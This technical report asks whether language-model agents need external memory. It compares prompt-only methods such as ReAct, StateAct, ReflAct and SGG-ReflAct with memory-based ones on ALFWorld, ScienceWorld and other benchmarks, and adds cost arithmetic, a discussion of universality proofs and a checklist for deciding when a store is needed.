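# Do Language-Model Agents Need External Memory? Prompt-Only and Memory-Based Methods on Multi-Step Tasks

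## What an agent can remember, and where it is kept

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads an observation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends or it reaches the step limit. Such agents handle customer requests, operate apps and write code. The model, called the backbone model, keeps nothing between calls, so anything the agent needs later must be stored outside it. The simplest place is the prompt, the text that the program sends with every call. Many developers also add a separate store. The program writes reflections, lessons, past runs or facts to it and copies them into later prompts.

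Researchers disagree about how much such a store helps. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) says that whether an agent has memory often matters more than which backbone model it uses. In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 memory methods with models that had the raw record in a long prompt. The long prompts were hard to beat, and memory helped mostly when the prompt was insufficient or the tasks were difficult. The evidence partly conflicts, but the two papers also define memory differently. Du counts the contents of the prompt as a kind of memory, while Wang and colleagues treat a long prompt as the alternative to memory.

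### One task, step by step

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) describes a short run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in which the model has to put a spray bottle on the toilet. The simulator first lists what is in the room: four cabinets, a countertop, a garbage can, two sinks, the toilet and some fittings. The model writes a thought, that the spray bottle is probably in a cabinet or on a surface and that it can check them one by one, and then an action, "go to cabinet 1". The simulator's output shows that cabinet 1 holds a cloth, a soap bar and a soap bottle. The model goes to cabinet 2, which is closed, opens it and finds a candle and a spray bottle. It takes the bottle, goes to the toilet and puts the bottle there. The episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, ends after these six actions.

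Throughout the run, the program keeps a running transcript of observations, thoughts and actions and sends it to the model again at every step. The model can produce the last command only because the prompt still contains the line about picking up the bottle. The model itself retains nothing from the earlier call that could replace that line, which is what Wang and colleagues mean when they call backbone models stateless.

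The ALFWorld prompt template in *State2State* (2026) has slots for the task, the number of steps so far, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation and the list of permitted actions. The program refills these slots at each step, and a setting determines how many past steps count as recent. If the agent opened a cabinet before that cut-off, the model can't tell that it was opened unless the agent goes back to look.

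So an agent's information can come from four places. The weights, the numbers fixed in training, supply the expectation that spray bottles are kept in cabinets. The prompt supplies the task and the transcript. The environment holds the bottle, which stays in cabinet 2 until somebody moves it, so an agent can often look again instead of remembering where it is. The fourth place is an external store, which the spray-bottle run does not have.

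A model may not use a fact even when it is in the prompt. *ReAct* (2022), which popularised writing thoughts between actions, reproduces a run by an agent that does not write them. The agent picks up a knife, walks to a countertop and tries to clean the knife in a sink it has not gone to. The simulator returns "Nothing happens", and the agent gets stuck repeating the same commands. The transcript already contained all of the agent's movements, so an external store would not have supplied any missing information.

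### The formal version

Wang and colleagues write the agent with memory as two lines. Leaving out their index for the episode, they are:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ₋₁, oₜ, mₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ, yₜ)

In the first line, oₜ is the new observation at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations and actions through the previous step, and mₜ is the memory state. The policy π, in practice the backbone model with its prompt, assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent draws its action aₜ from that distribution. In the second line, after the environment returns its feedback yₜ, an update function U computes the new memory state from the old one and what has just happened.

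U can be simple or elaborate. Du insists that in a well-designed system it does more than append, and also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. Du also warns that one bad write can spoil the agent's decisions for many steps afterwards. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split the work into three operations. Formation picks out of recent events what might be useful later, evolution merges it into what the store already holds, and retrieval selects the part of the store that goes into the next prompt. This split helps locate faults, because an agent that repeats an old mistake may never have written it down, may have overwritten the note, or may have kept the note but failed to retrieve it.

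Prompt-only methods have no memory term m. Kim and colleagues define their agent without m or an update function. At each step, the context is the history plus the new observation. The model generates a thought from that context, then an action from the context and the thought. Hu and colleagues include a memory input but allow it to be null, which covers the same case.

In the systems that Wang and colleagues compare, the model receives the memory m as text in its prompt. They give every memory method two functions, one that returns text for the prompt and one that updates the store. A lesson from the store may therefore look exactly like an instruction from a human developer, even though the two reached the prompt in different ways.

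### Where prompt-only work ends

In this report, external memory means a store outside the prompt that the agent's program writes to during or after a run and later reads back into the prompt. A prompt-only method uses only fixed instructions, fixed examples and the current transcript.

Surveys usually define memory more broadly. Du counts whatever fits in the context window, the largest amount of text a model can read in one call, as working memory. The formalism of Hu and colleagues counts even a collection of raw observations as memory. Under either definition, the spray-bottle agent and practically every other agent have memory, which leaves nothing to compare a memory method with. The narrower definition makes the comparison possible, though several common designs are borderline cases.

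Rozanov and Rei (2024), in *StateAct*, build a prompt-only agent whose ALFWorld prompt contains two examples of successful runs for each type of task, followed by the current run. Hu and colleagues remark that such examples can be taken for long-term memory. This is understandable, since they are records of past successes put to new use. But nothing the agent does changes them, so they belong to the prompt. Examples count as memory if they come from the agent's own record, because they then depend on what the agent did before. Rozanov and Rei describe an earlier method of this kind, ExpeL, which collects successful runs and looks up the closest one for each new task.

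StateAct also has a scratchpad. Before each action, the model writes down the goal, its current location, what it is carrying and the places it has visited. This is prompt-only, although it is a way of remembering in the everyday sense, because the notes are kept in the transcript. The program resends them with everything else, and they disappear when the episode ends. In-step reflection, in which the model writes a thought about its present state and goal before acting, is also prompt-only because the thought is stored nowhere else. If the agent instead writes its notes to a file, and the program reloads the file after dropping the older part of the transcript, the file is a store, even if it is in the environment.

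A summary that replaces old transcript is the hardest case to classify. Hu and colleagues say that here the boundary between managing the prompt and maintaining short-term memory "effectively dissolves". The formal version helps somewhat. Once the summary has replaced the early steps, the history no longer contains them, and the program rewrites the summary from its previous version and the latest events, which is what U does to m. The summary is therefore better classed as memory that lasts for one episode. It also fails the way memory does. Du describes how each round of summarising drops rare details, until an instruction such as never to touch the production database is lost. Cutting off the oldest steps, as the State2State template does, writes nothing and so creates no memory.

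Human-written instruction files are easier to classify. In *τ-bench*, a customer-service test by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at the company Sierra, the agent works under a policy document that, for example, allows customers to exchange an order only after delivery. The agent reads the document but never edits it. Such a file is a fixed instruction, whatever its length, until the agent starts adding to it.

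A search index keeps documents outside the prompt. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, for example, the agent can search a simulated bank's 698 documents, which total about 195,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Placing retrieved passages in the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Since the agent only reads the bank's documents, they are reference material rather than memory. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the techniques by their focus: retrieval for RAG, capacity for long prompts, and, for memory, a life cycle of deciding what to store, when to revise it and when to delete it. The same search engine applied to the agent's own past transcripts would count as memory, with a simple U that only stores them.

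The last case is ACE, a method that keeps a playbook of advice in the prompt and revises it after each task. Wang and colleagues correctly class it as procedural long-term memory, because the playbook persists after an episode ends and its contents come from what happened in earlier ones. It looks like pure prompting because it needs no database and, at any single call, resembles an ordinary long instruction.

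Some systems store what they learn in the model's weights through further training. Han and colleagues note that this kind of memory is harder to inspect and edit than text in an external store. It also changes the backbone model itself rather than the system around it.

### One episode or many, facts or know-how

Stores differ in how long they last. In-episode memory lasts for one attempt, and the program clears it at the end. It lets an agent continue a task whose transcript has outgrown the prompt. Cross-episode memory carries over to later attempts or tasks. Wang and colleagues update it after each episode, keep it for further episodes in the same environment, and reset it when they move to an unrelated one. In their transfer tests, they build the store in one environment and freeze it before testing in another, so any benefit from memory comes from what the store already held. If the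 store kept updating, it would also add information from the test tasks, and the score could depend on their order.

Stores also differ in what they hold. Wang and colleagues separate knowledge, such as facts, preferences and rules, from execution, such as routines, progress and ways of solving a problem. Hu and colleagues similarly separate factual from experiential memory, and add working memory for the current task. From the spray-bottle run, an agent might keep the fact that the bottle was in cabinet 2, or know-how such as opening closed cabinets before moving on. On a second attempt at the same task, the fact nearly gives the agent the answer. It is useless in another house, though the know-how may still help. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) sets one group of test tasks in rooms that never occur in training, with different furniture and layouts. In those rooms, an agent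 can use habits stored from the training tasks, but not stored locations.

Know-how can also be a trivial detail. Rozanov and Rei noticed that ALFWorld accepted the command to put an object down only if it contained the literal string "in/on", and rejected plain "in" or "on". They fixed this with a few lines of code that translated the command, and a later release of ALFWorld changed the command. An agent with a memory store could have learned the quirk from its failures and scored better, but an agent without one could also have scored better if its developer had added a sentence to the prompt.

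### The test environments

A handful of test environments recur in this research. Three are simulated worlds that the agent explores through text.

ALFWorld has six types of household task, which involve placing, cleaning, heating, cooling or examining objects. The agent sees only what is at its current location, and a failed command returns "Nothing happens" without explaining why. The usual test set is the 134 tasks in unseen rooms. Wang and colleagues list 200 tasks, so their percentages are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.

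*ScienceWorld* (2022) has 30 types of elementary-school science task, such as changing the state of a substance, in a simulated world with heat, circuits, chemistry and living things. It gives partial credit for progress. Kim and colleagues found that its success flag could be set too early, so they counted a task as solved only if its progress score was at least 0.7.

*WebShop* (2022) is a mock online shop with over 1.1 million real products, where the agent must find and buy one that fits a written request. Rozanov and Rei give a maximum of fifteen steps per run, compared with fifty in ALFWorld.

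The next group tests how well agents use software tools. In *AppWorld*, by Trivedi, Khot and colleagues (2024), the agent writes code to carry out 750 everyday tasks across nine simulated apps with 457 functions in total. Automatic tests check the final state of the apps, including whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone.

τ-bench puts the agent in a conversation with a customer whom another language model plays. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and scores a run by the final state of the database and by whether the customer got the necessary information. Its measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, which is a good deal harsher than success on average. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too and the agent has to guide their use. The bank with the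 searchable documents, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) describe in full, came with τ³-Bench in March 2026, along with tests of spoken conversation.

BFCL multi-turn is the part of *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* in which requests arrive over several turns. The agent calls functions in a simulated file system, vehicle, trading account or travel-booking service. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a testing toolkit, the evaluation checks the state of the system at the end of each turn, and harder variants leave out a needed parameter or function, or add extra text to the prompt.

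LoCoMo and LongMemEval test question answering over long conversations that span many sessions. *LongMemEval* (2024) covers five abilities: extracting information, combining it across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and declining to answer when the record has no answer. Neither benchmark requires the system to act. Wang and colleagues point out that a good score on either therefore doesn't show whether the same memory would help an agent choose its next tool call.

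## Working out whether the task calls for a store

Many authors assume that agents need external memory. *ActiveMem* (2026) calls it "essential" for long tasks that exceed the context window. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent needs a store because the model keeps no state between calls and a long task produces more text than the context window can hold.

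The first two premises are true. The third is true of fewer tasks than it used to be. The conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, usually unstated, that a later step needs the lost text and the agent can't get the information any other way.

### Testing the premises

The spray-bottle run bore out the first premise, but an ordinary transcript carried everything the model needed from one call to the next. Anthropic tells developers that the history they send can include replies its model Claude never gave. In a beta feature called message threads, Anthropic's servers keep the conversation until five minutes after the last request, so the program sends only what is new, but the model itself retains no more than it does without the feature.

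Context windows are finite, but they have grown greatly since January 2023, when the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans gave 4,096 tokens as an example of a model's limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens with a book of 500,000 words, or about 670,000 tokens. OpenAI's developer page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, so that book would now fit in a single prompt. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens even for Haiku 5.5, one of the company's smaller models.

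Most standard test episodes, such as the short runs in WebShop and ALFWorld, are far too short to fill a million-token window. Even the full set of bank documents in τ³-Bench would fit in one prompt. But some real work is much longer. Anthropic reports that its Fable 5 model stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks and does better when it can use its own notes. A million-token window can't hold a run of that length, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026) correctly argues that a long enough task will outgrow any window.

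Du illustrates the case for memory with a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without memory, it rediscovers the directory layout every Monday, reads the same README again and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The layout and the README are still in the codebase, so looking at them again takes only a few steps. Forgetting the failed fix is more serious, because the code may contain no record of it.

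Du also states the point formally. An agent usually can't see the full state of its environment, so it has to act partly on its history. The purpose of memory is to keep a sufficient statistic of that history, meaning a summary that is as good as the whole record for choosing the next action. The summary can leave out anything that the current observation shows or that the agent can easily look up.

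### How quickly a transcript grows

A developer can estimate whether a transcript will fit before building anything. Let F be the length of the fixed prompt and s the number of tokens that each step adds. The prompt at step n, and the total that the model reads over n steps, are:

Pₙ = F + (n − 1)s

Tₙ = nF + s·n(n − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a fixed prompt of 2,000 tokens and each step adds 300, the prompt is 16,700 tokens long at step 50, and the model has processed 467,500 tokens in total. At step 1,000, after 20 times as many steps, the prompt is 301,700 tokens long and the total is about 152 million, or about 325 times as many. The prompt grows linearly with the number of steps, but the total grows roughly with the square of that number because the program resends every old step each time.

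With these numbers, the prompt outgrows a 4,096-token window at step 8, a 128,000-token window at step 422, and GPT-6 Astra's input limit at step 3,068. These step counts are very sensitive to s. If the agent reads whole files and adds 10,000 tokens at each step, it can take only 93 steps within Astra's limit. Measuring s on a few real runs is better than guessing.

Prompt caching makes the rereading much cheaper. The provider keeps the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The table applies those prices to the example, with every token costing the full price once and the cache price after that. It leaves out the model's output and any surcharge for writing to the cache.

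| Steps | Last prompt (tokens) | Total read (tokens) | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16,700 | 467,500 | $3.74 | $0.22 |
| 1,000 | 301,700 | 151,850,000 | $1,215 | $33 |

*Agent Memory* (2026) treats keeping the full history in the context window as the natural baseline, and argues that an external store limits how much text the model must process for each query. That is a strong reason to add a store when a run costs $1,215, but a weaker one at $33, since a store has costs of its own, particularly if a model writes the entries. A program that edits the early part of the prompt at every step also loses most of the caching discount, because the start of the prompt no longer matches the cached version.

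Caching does not shorten the prompt. At step 1,000, the prompt still takes up 301,700 tokens of the window, and the model still has to find the relevant line in it. According to *The Horizon Gap*, models use information near the beginning and end of a long prompt more reliably than information in the middle. A transcript can therefore become unusable before it exceeds the window, and experiments are needed to determine how much trimming or summarising it helps.

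### What the universality proofs show

Some theoretical results seem to bear directly on whether a model needs external memory. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, starts from the limits of a model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same input. Such a model can receive only finitely many different inputs, so it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that cannot carry out some computations.

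Schuurmans then adds a read-write memory, a dictionary that links names to values, and uses the model as the processor of a simple computer. In each cycle, the program:

1. fetches the next prompt from a set place in the dictionary;
2. fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to;
3. calls the model;
4. searches the output for assignments and applies them to the dictionary, including one that selects the next prompt.

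Schuurmans wrote a set of prompts that make a language model with external memory imitate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, and a universal one can run any algorithm. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols. When it is in state A and reads a 0, for example, it writes a 0, moves one place right and goes into state B. The model only has to output the text for that one update. Schuurmans tested Flan-U-PaLM 540B on all 29 distinct cases, and it got every one right. Since no other case can come up, the system imitates the machine exactly, however long it runs.

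The proof assumes unlimited memory, a model set to give repeatable outputs, and text-matching code outside the model. Schuurmans also says the model's behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable results from if-then-else instructions.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the dictionary and the text-matching code and used what they call extended autoregressive decoding. The model reads two symbols at the front of a long string, the program adds the model's output to the end, and the reading position moves forward by one symbol. The model eventually reaches its own earlier output, so the string works as a queue that holds everything the computation needs. They derived 2,027 rules that make such a queue imitate the same universal machine, put them in the system prompt, and checked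 that gemini-1.5-pro-001 followed each one. All but 16 of the rules add a single symbol. The other 16 add two, and without them the string could never grow and the system would not be universal.

The paper concludes that the model is universal without help. This is true in the sense that the model needs no separate database, but the string can be far longer than anything the model sees in one call. The program stores the string, writes the model's output to it and later feeds that output back, so the string is in effect an external store. It is also very slow to use. Moving the machine's head one place right on a string of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + 3n calls to the model, or 980,400 calls for 100 symbols.

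Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system's theoretical power depends more on how its program manages the context than on the model. They hold the model and its window fixed and vary only the rule for what goes into the window. If the program keeps replacing old text with a summary, the system can do no more than a finite automaton, so it can't, for instance, check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. *MEM1* (2025) similarly trains agents to keep rewriting a compact internal state and discard earlier steps. If the program instead appends one token at a time to a queue, the system has working space proportional to its input. With a read-write memory, it can compute anything computable. Cui and colleagues exclude programs that can run arbitrary code, as many practical agents can, because a system that can call Python is universal whatever model it contains.

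These proofs don't help a developer decide whether to add a store. They concern inputs of unlimited length, but an ALFWorld run stops at fifty steps, and a large enough context window can hold the whole record of any task with a fixed maximum length. The proofs also assume that someone has already written the algorithm. An agent looking for a spray bottle has to work out what to do, and proving that the model can follow 2,027 given rules doesn't show how well it will choose its actions.

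In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) showed that even randomly initialised language models are computationally universal. The researchers trained only an encoder and a decoder, which translated symbols into and out of a form the frozen model handled correctly. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program rather than giving it its computational power. Since even an untrained model can be universal, universality can't be what separates an agent that needs a store from one that doesn't.

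### A checklist

A more useful approach is to list the information each step of the task needs and check where that information is.

1. Is it in the weights? Then the agent needs no note about it, though a few trial runs should show whether the model uses what it knows.
2. Is it in the fixed prompt, or could a developer put it there? Rules and known quirks of the software belong here, as long as somebody knows them in advance and they rarely change.
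3. Is it in the current transcript? If so, check that the longest likely run fits in the window, and that the model still uses early details when the prompt is long. If either check fails, the agent needs an in-episode store, and a running summary counts as one.
4. Is it in the environment? Then the agent can look again. The cost is extra steps, which matters if the task has a tight limit, and some things, such as a page that has since changed, are gone for good.
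5. Is it only in an earlier episode? Then the agent needs a cross-episode store. A larger window doesn't help by itself, because the program starts a new transcript for each episode, and the old one is available only if the program saved it.

A task requires a store only in the fifth case, or when the transcript overflows or becomes unusable. Saving an earlier episode is worthwhile only if it contains something that helps with later tasks, and experiments on reusing lessons have to show whether it does.

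For Du's debugging assistant, the directory layout and the README fall under the fourth question. So does Friday's failed fix, if the build system logged the crash along with the change that caused it. If it didn't, the fix falls under the fifth question and the assistant needs a store, though a file with one line for each failed attempt might be enough. Another of Du's examples is a scheduling assistant that should never ask for a user's birthday twice. The birthday is in the environment too, since the agent can ask again. But repeated questions burden the user, and that can justify a store even where the task doesn't strictly require one.

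## Building a strong agent from prompts alone

As the run with the knife showed, an agent can fail even though its transcript contains everything it needs. A different prompt may then get the model to use that information. The best-known prompt-only methods do this by changing what the model writes before each action. Their scores also matter when judging a memory method, because external memory that improves a poorly prompted agent may add nothing to a well-prompted one.

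### ReAct and how it fails

ReAct, the 2022 method that many later agents build on, treats writing a thought as one more kind of action. At each step, the model can either send a command to the environment or write a thought in free text, which is added to the transcript but doesn't change the environment. In ALFWorld, the model uses thoughts to break the goal into parts, note which parts are done, choose the next one, and guess where an object is likely to be.

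The model learns this format from examples in the prompt. *ReAct* gave the language model PaLM-540B two solved runs of the same type as the test task. Across six choices of examples, the agent solved an average of 57% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, with a range of 48% to 71%. With the thoughts removed from the same examples, it solved at most 45%.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's results. They replaced the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, and the rates of two GPT-3.5 models changed by less than four points, but Claude Opus's rate fell from 56.6% to 30%. Their conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters therefore fits the OpenAI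 models better than it fits Anthropic's. They also found that success rates collapsed when the examples came from a different type of task. A ReAct score on ALFWorld therefore depends heavily on help from the developer, who has to know the task types in advance and supply solved examples of each.

ReAct agents fail in a few recurring ways. They lose track of their state, as in Kim and colleagues' example of a ScienceWorld agent that finds a piece of lead, wrongly assumes it is already carrying it, and goes on without it. They also get stuck in loops, as when an ALFWorld agent looking for a soap bar takes a soap bottle out of cabinet 1, puts it back, and then decides to search cabinet 1. Over long runs, they drift from the goal, which Rozanov and Rei attribute to the growing distance between the original instruction and the latest step. In each case, the prompt still contained the information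 that would have prevented the mistake.

### StateAct: restating the goal and the state

StateAct tackles these failures with its scratchpad, in which the model writes out the easily lost information at every step. In one ALFWorld run, the agent learns that there is a tomato on countertop 2. In a single call, the model then writes:

1. the goal, which is to put a clean tomato in the fridge;
2. its current location, countertop 2;
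3. its inventory, which is empty;
4. the places it has visited, table 1 and countertop 1;
5. a thought, that it has found the tomato and now needs to take it;
6. the action, "take tomato 1".

The program passes only the action to the simulator. Restating the goal puts a copy of the instruction right next to the decision, instead of thousands of tokens earlier. The location, inventory and list of visited places work like the intermediate results in a long calculation, and they can be wrong. Rozanov and Rei checked them against a log they reconstructed from the agent's accepted commands and found that the model's version of the state was correct 88% of the time.

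With GPT-3.5 on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, Rozanov and Rei measured 64% for ReAct and 77% for StateAct, which used the same example runs with the extra fields added. AutoGuide scored 79% by adding to ReAct a store of guidelines derived from training runs and retrieving the ones that fit the agent's current situation. The two-point gap is about three tasks in single runs, and Rozanov and Rei took AutoGuide's figure from its own paper, so the comparison can't establish which method is better. It does show that a prompt can close most of the gap between ReAct and a memory method. Retrieved guidelines might still improve StateAct, but Rozanov and Rei left that combination to future work.

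The average number of steps fell from 31.5 with ReAct to 19.1 with StateAct. Failed runs tend to be long, so part of this drop may come from solving more tasks. But StateAct also did better on long runs. Of the runs that lasted 40 to 50 steps, ReAct solved none of 24, while StateAct solved four of six. StateAct's shorter runs made up for its longer prompt, so a full test cost about $8 with either method.

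The benefit varied by model. The average ALFWorld score across five open models rose from 58% to 66%, but most of that gain came from Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 10% to 46%. The other four gained 1.5 points on average, although Gemma-2-27B lost three.

### ReflAct: comparing the state with the goal

ReflAct, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2025, changes one instruction and the examples that go with it. In their ReAct baseline, the model reasons about its next action. In ReflAct, it must "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" and then output an action. In the spray-bottle example, the ReAct thought is that the agent has found the bottle and needs to take it. The ReflAct thought is that the agent is at cabinet 2 and has found the bottle, which brings it closer to putting the bottle on the toilet.

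The reason for the change is that a thought has a very strong influence on the next action. Kim and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the model's action distribution:

H = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the model assigns to action a. The entropy is zero if the model is certain of one action, and it grows as the probability spreads over more actions. For Llama-3.1-8B on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, the average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct's thoughts. If the logarithms are natural, this is like going from an even choice among 3.4 actions to one among 1.35.

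A model with low entropy is confident, but it can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues took a run in which the agent had to heat an apple, stopped it just after the agent opened the microwave, and inserted different thoughts into the otherwise identical transcript. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while incorrect thoughts shifted it towards unsuitable ones. Over the whole test set, ReAct's thoughts helped the agent complete some tasks that it failed without them, but also made it fail some that it otherwise completed, even with GPT-4o.

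The main experiment compared ReflAct with an agent that writes no thoughts, with ReAct, and with a method that Kim and colleagues call Plan-and-Act, in which the model makes a plan at the first step and then acts without further thoughts. Besides ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the tests included Jericho, a collection of text adventure games. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Environment | Backbone model | No thoughts | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | ReflAct |
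|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4o | 50.2 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| ScienceWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 21.8 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 58.8 |
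| ScienceWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 33.2 |
| Jericho | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Jericho | GPT-4o-mini | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Jericho | Llama-3.1-70B | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Jericho | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

ReflAct came first or tied for first in every row of the table, which is better evidence than any single number because some of the margins are tiny. Its 1.9-point lead over ReAct with GPT-4o in ScienceWorld comes to four tasks out of 211, and five points in Jericho is one game out of 20. Plan-and-Act roughly matched ReAct with GPT-4o, so a strong model may need only one good plan. In ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B did little better with a plan than with no thoughts, and Kim and colleagues say that weaker models have trouble remembering and following the plan.

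One run shows how the reflections help. The agent picks up a lettuce and tries to cool it with a fridge it has not gone to, much as the ReAct paper's agent without thoughts tried to clean a knife in a distant sink. The simulator returns "Nothing happens". In its next reflection, the model writes that it has to be at the fridge for the command to work, and it then goes there and cools the lettuce. Kim and colleagues found no ALFWorld task on which only ReflAct failed. ReflAct also beat ReAct agents with the add-on modules Reflexion and WKM.

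### Do the two papers conflict?

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the model has to reflect or only needs to state the facts. They conclude that writing out the state or the goal without reflecting does worse than ReAct. This seems to contradict StateAct, which gets its gains by making the model write out both. Rozanov and Rei ran similar tests on their five open models, so the ALFWorld results can be compared, in percent.

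| What the model writes before acting | Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Rozanov and Rei, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about the next action (ReAct) | 29.1 | 58 |
| State | 28.4 | 51 |
| Goal | 20.9 | 63 |
| State and goal | 29.9 | 56 |
| State, goal and thought about the next action | 39.6 | 66 |
| Reflection on the state relative to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5 | not tested |

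In StateAct, the model writes down the goal, its current state and a thought about what to do next. Without the thought, StateAct did about as well as ReAct in both experiments. With it, StateAct scored 10.5 points higher than ReAct in one experiment and 8 points higher in the other.

The results differ on whether restating the goal alone helps. It hurt Llama-3.1-8B but helped the five other models on average, and in Rozanov and Rei's data it accounts for most of StateAct's advantage on ALFWorld. Both the models and the example runs differed, so the cause is hard to isolate. Results also vary by environment. In ScienceWorld, all of Kim and colleagues' variants that only added stated facts, including the one with a thought, scored below ReAct. In WebShop, Rozanov and Rei got their best average, 31%, by having the agent write out the state without a thought, compared with 26% for ReAct. Developers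 should therefore test these fields separately on their own task.

An older experiment makes ReflAct's success a little puzzling. *ReAct* tested a version of its agent whose thoughts covered only the state of the environment and what remained to be done. Its best prompt solved 53% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71% for ordinary ReAct, because the agent misjudged when a part of the task was finished and had trouble guessing where objects would be. ReflAct's instruction sounds similar. But the ReflAct prompt printed in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, by Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), contains an example whose first "reflection" is a complete plan to find a lettuce, clean it and put it on the table, with a list of the most likely places to look, starting with the fridge. ReflAct agents may therefore still learn planning and common sense from the examples.

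It is also uncertain how much better reflecting is than stating. ReflAct's 60.5% is far above the 39.6% for state, goal and thought together, but Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, could not reproduce this result when they reimplemented the methods in a single codebase and ran them on three of the same models. The table shows ALFWorld success rates in percent.

| Backbone model | Kim and colleagues: ReAct | Kim and colleagues: ReflAct | Jung and Jung: ReAct | Jung and Jung: ReflAct |
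|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 93.3 | 80.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 | 66.4 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 60.5 | 29.9 | 35.8 |

With the two OpenAI models, the gain from ReflAct was slightly larger than in the original paper. With Llama-3.1-8B, it shrank from 31 points to six. ReAct's score with that model was almost the same as in the original paper, so a generally harder test setup probably doesn't explain the drop. The 31-point gain is therefore ReflAct's least reliable result as well as its most impressive, while the gain of eight or nine points with GPT-4o looks solid.

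*MetaAct* (2026) reports less favourable results on 60 ScienceWorld tasks, with the examples, step limit and model held fixed. ReAct and ReflAct each solved three tasks, though ReflAct earned more partial credit (31.9 points versus 27.5) and took fewer steps (17.9 versus 24.5). The agents kept making an irreversible mistake with the simulator's "focus" command, and clearer reasoning about the state did not prevent it. A version with executable constraints on the agent's actions solved 18 tasks but used almost three times as many tokens per episode as ReflAct.

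### Adding sub-goals

Early in a long task, the final goal can be too far away to guide the next action, so Jung and Jung add one call to the model before the episode starts to divide the task into four sub-goals. This plan stays at the front of the prompt. At each step, the model names the sub-goal it is working on, reflects on its state relative to that sub-goal, and chooses an action. The plan disappears when the episode ends, so the agent still learns nothing from one task to the next.

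This method, SGG-ReflAct, had a higher success rate than ReflAct in all nine combinations of three models and three environments. With GPT-4o on ALFWorld, the difference was a single task (90.3% compared with 89.6%). Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 35.8% to 50.7% on ALFWorld and from 25.6% to 33.6% on ScienceWorld. All these figures come from one random seed.

In a ScienceWorld ablation, Jung and Jung gave the Llama agent the plan but kept ReflAct's original instruction to compare its state with the final goal. Success rose by only 1.9 points. Telling the agent to compare its state with the current sub-goal instead added the other 6.1 points of the eight-point gain. The plan helped little without an instruction on how to use it, and the same could be true of text from a memory store.

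Sub-goals also reduced the number of commands that the simulator rejected. With ReflAct, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's commands that were rejected rose from 14.5% in the first third of an episode to 71.4% in the last third. With SGG-ReflAct, the share in the last third was 49.7%. The gains were largest on tasks whose steps must come in a strict order. ReflAct solved none of the nine boiling tasks, while SGG-ReflAct solved five. On the 18 paint-mixing tasks, the number solved rose from one to 11. SGG-ReflAct did worse than ReflAct on questions about which animal lives longest or shortest, solving 16 of 30 compared with ReflAct's 20. Those tasks need only two ordered actions, but the planner always produces four sub-goals.

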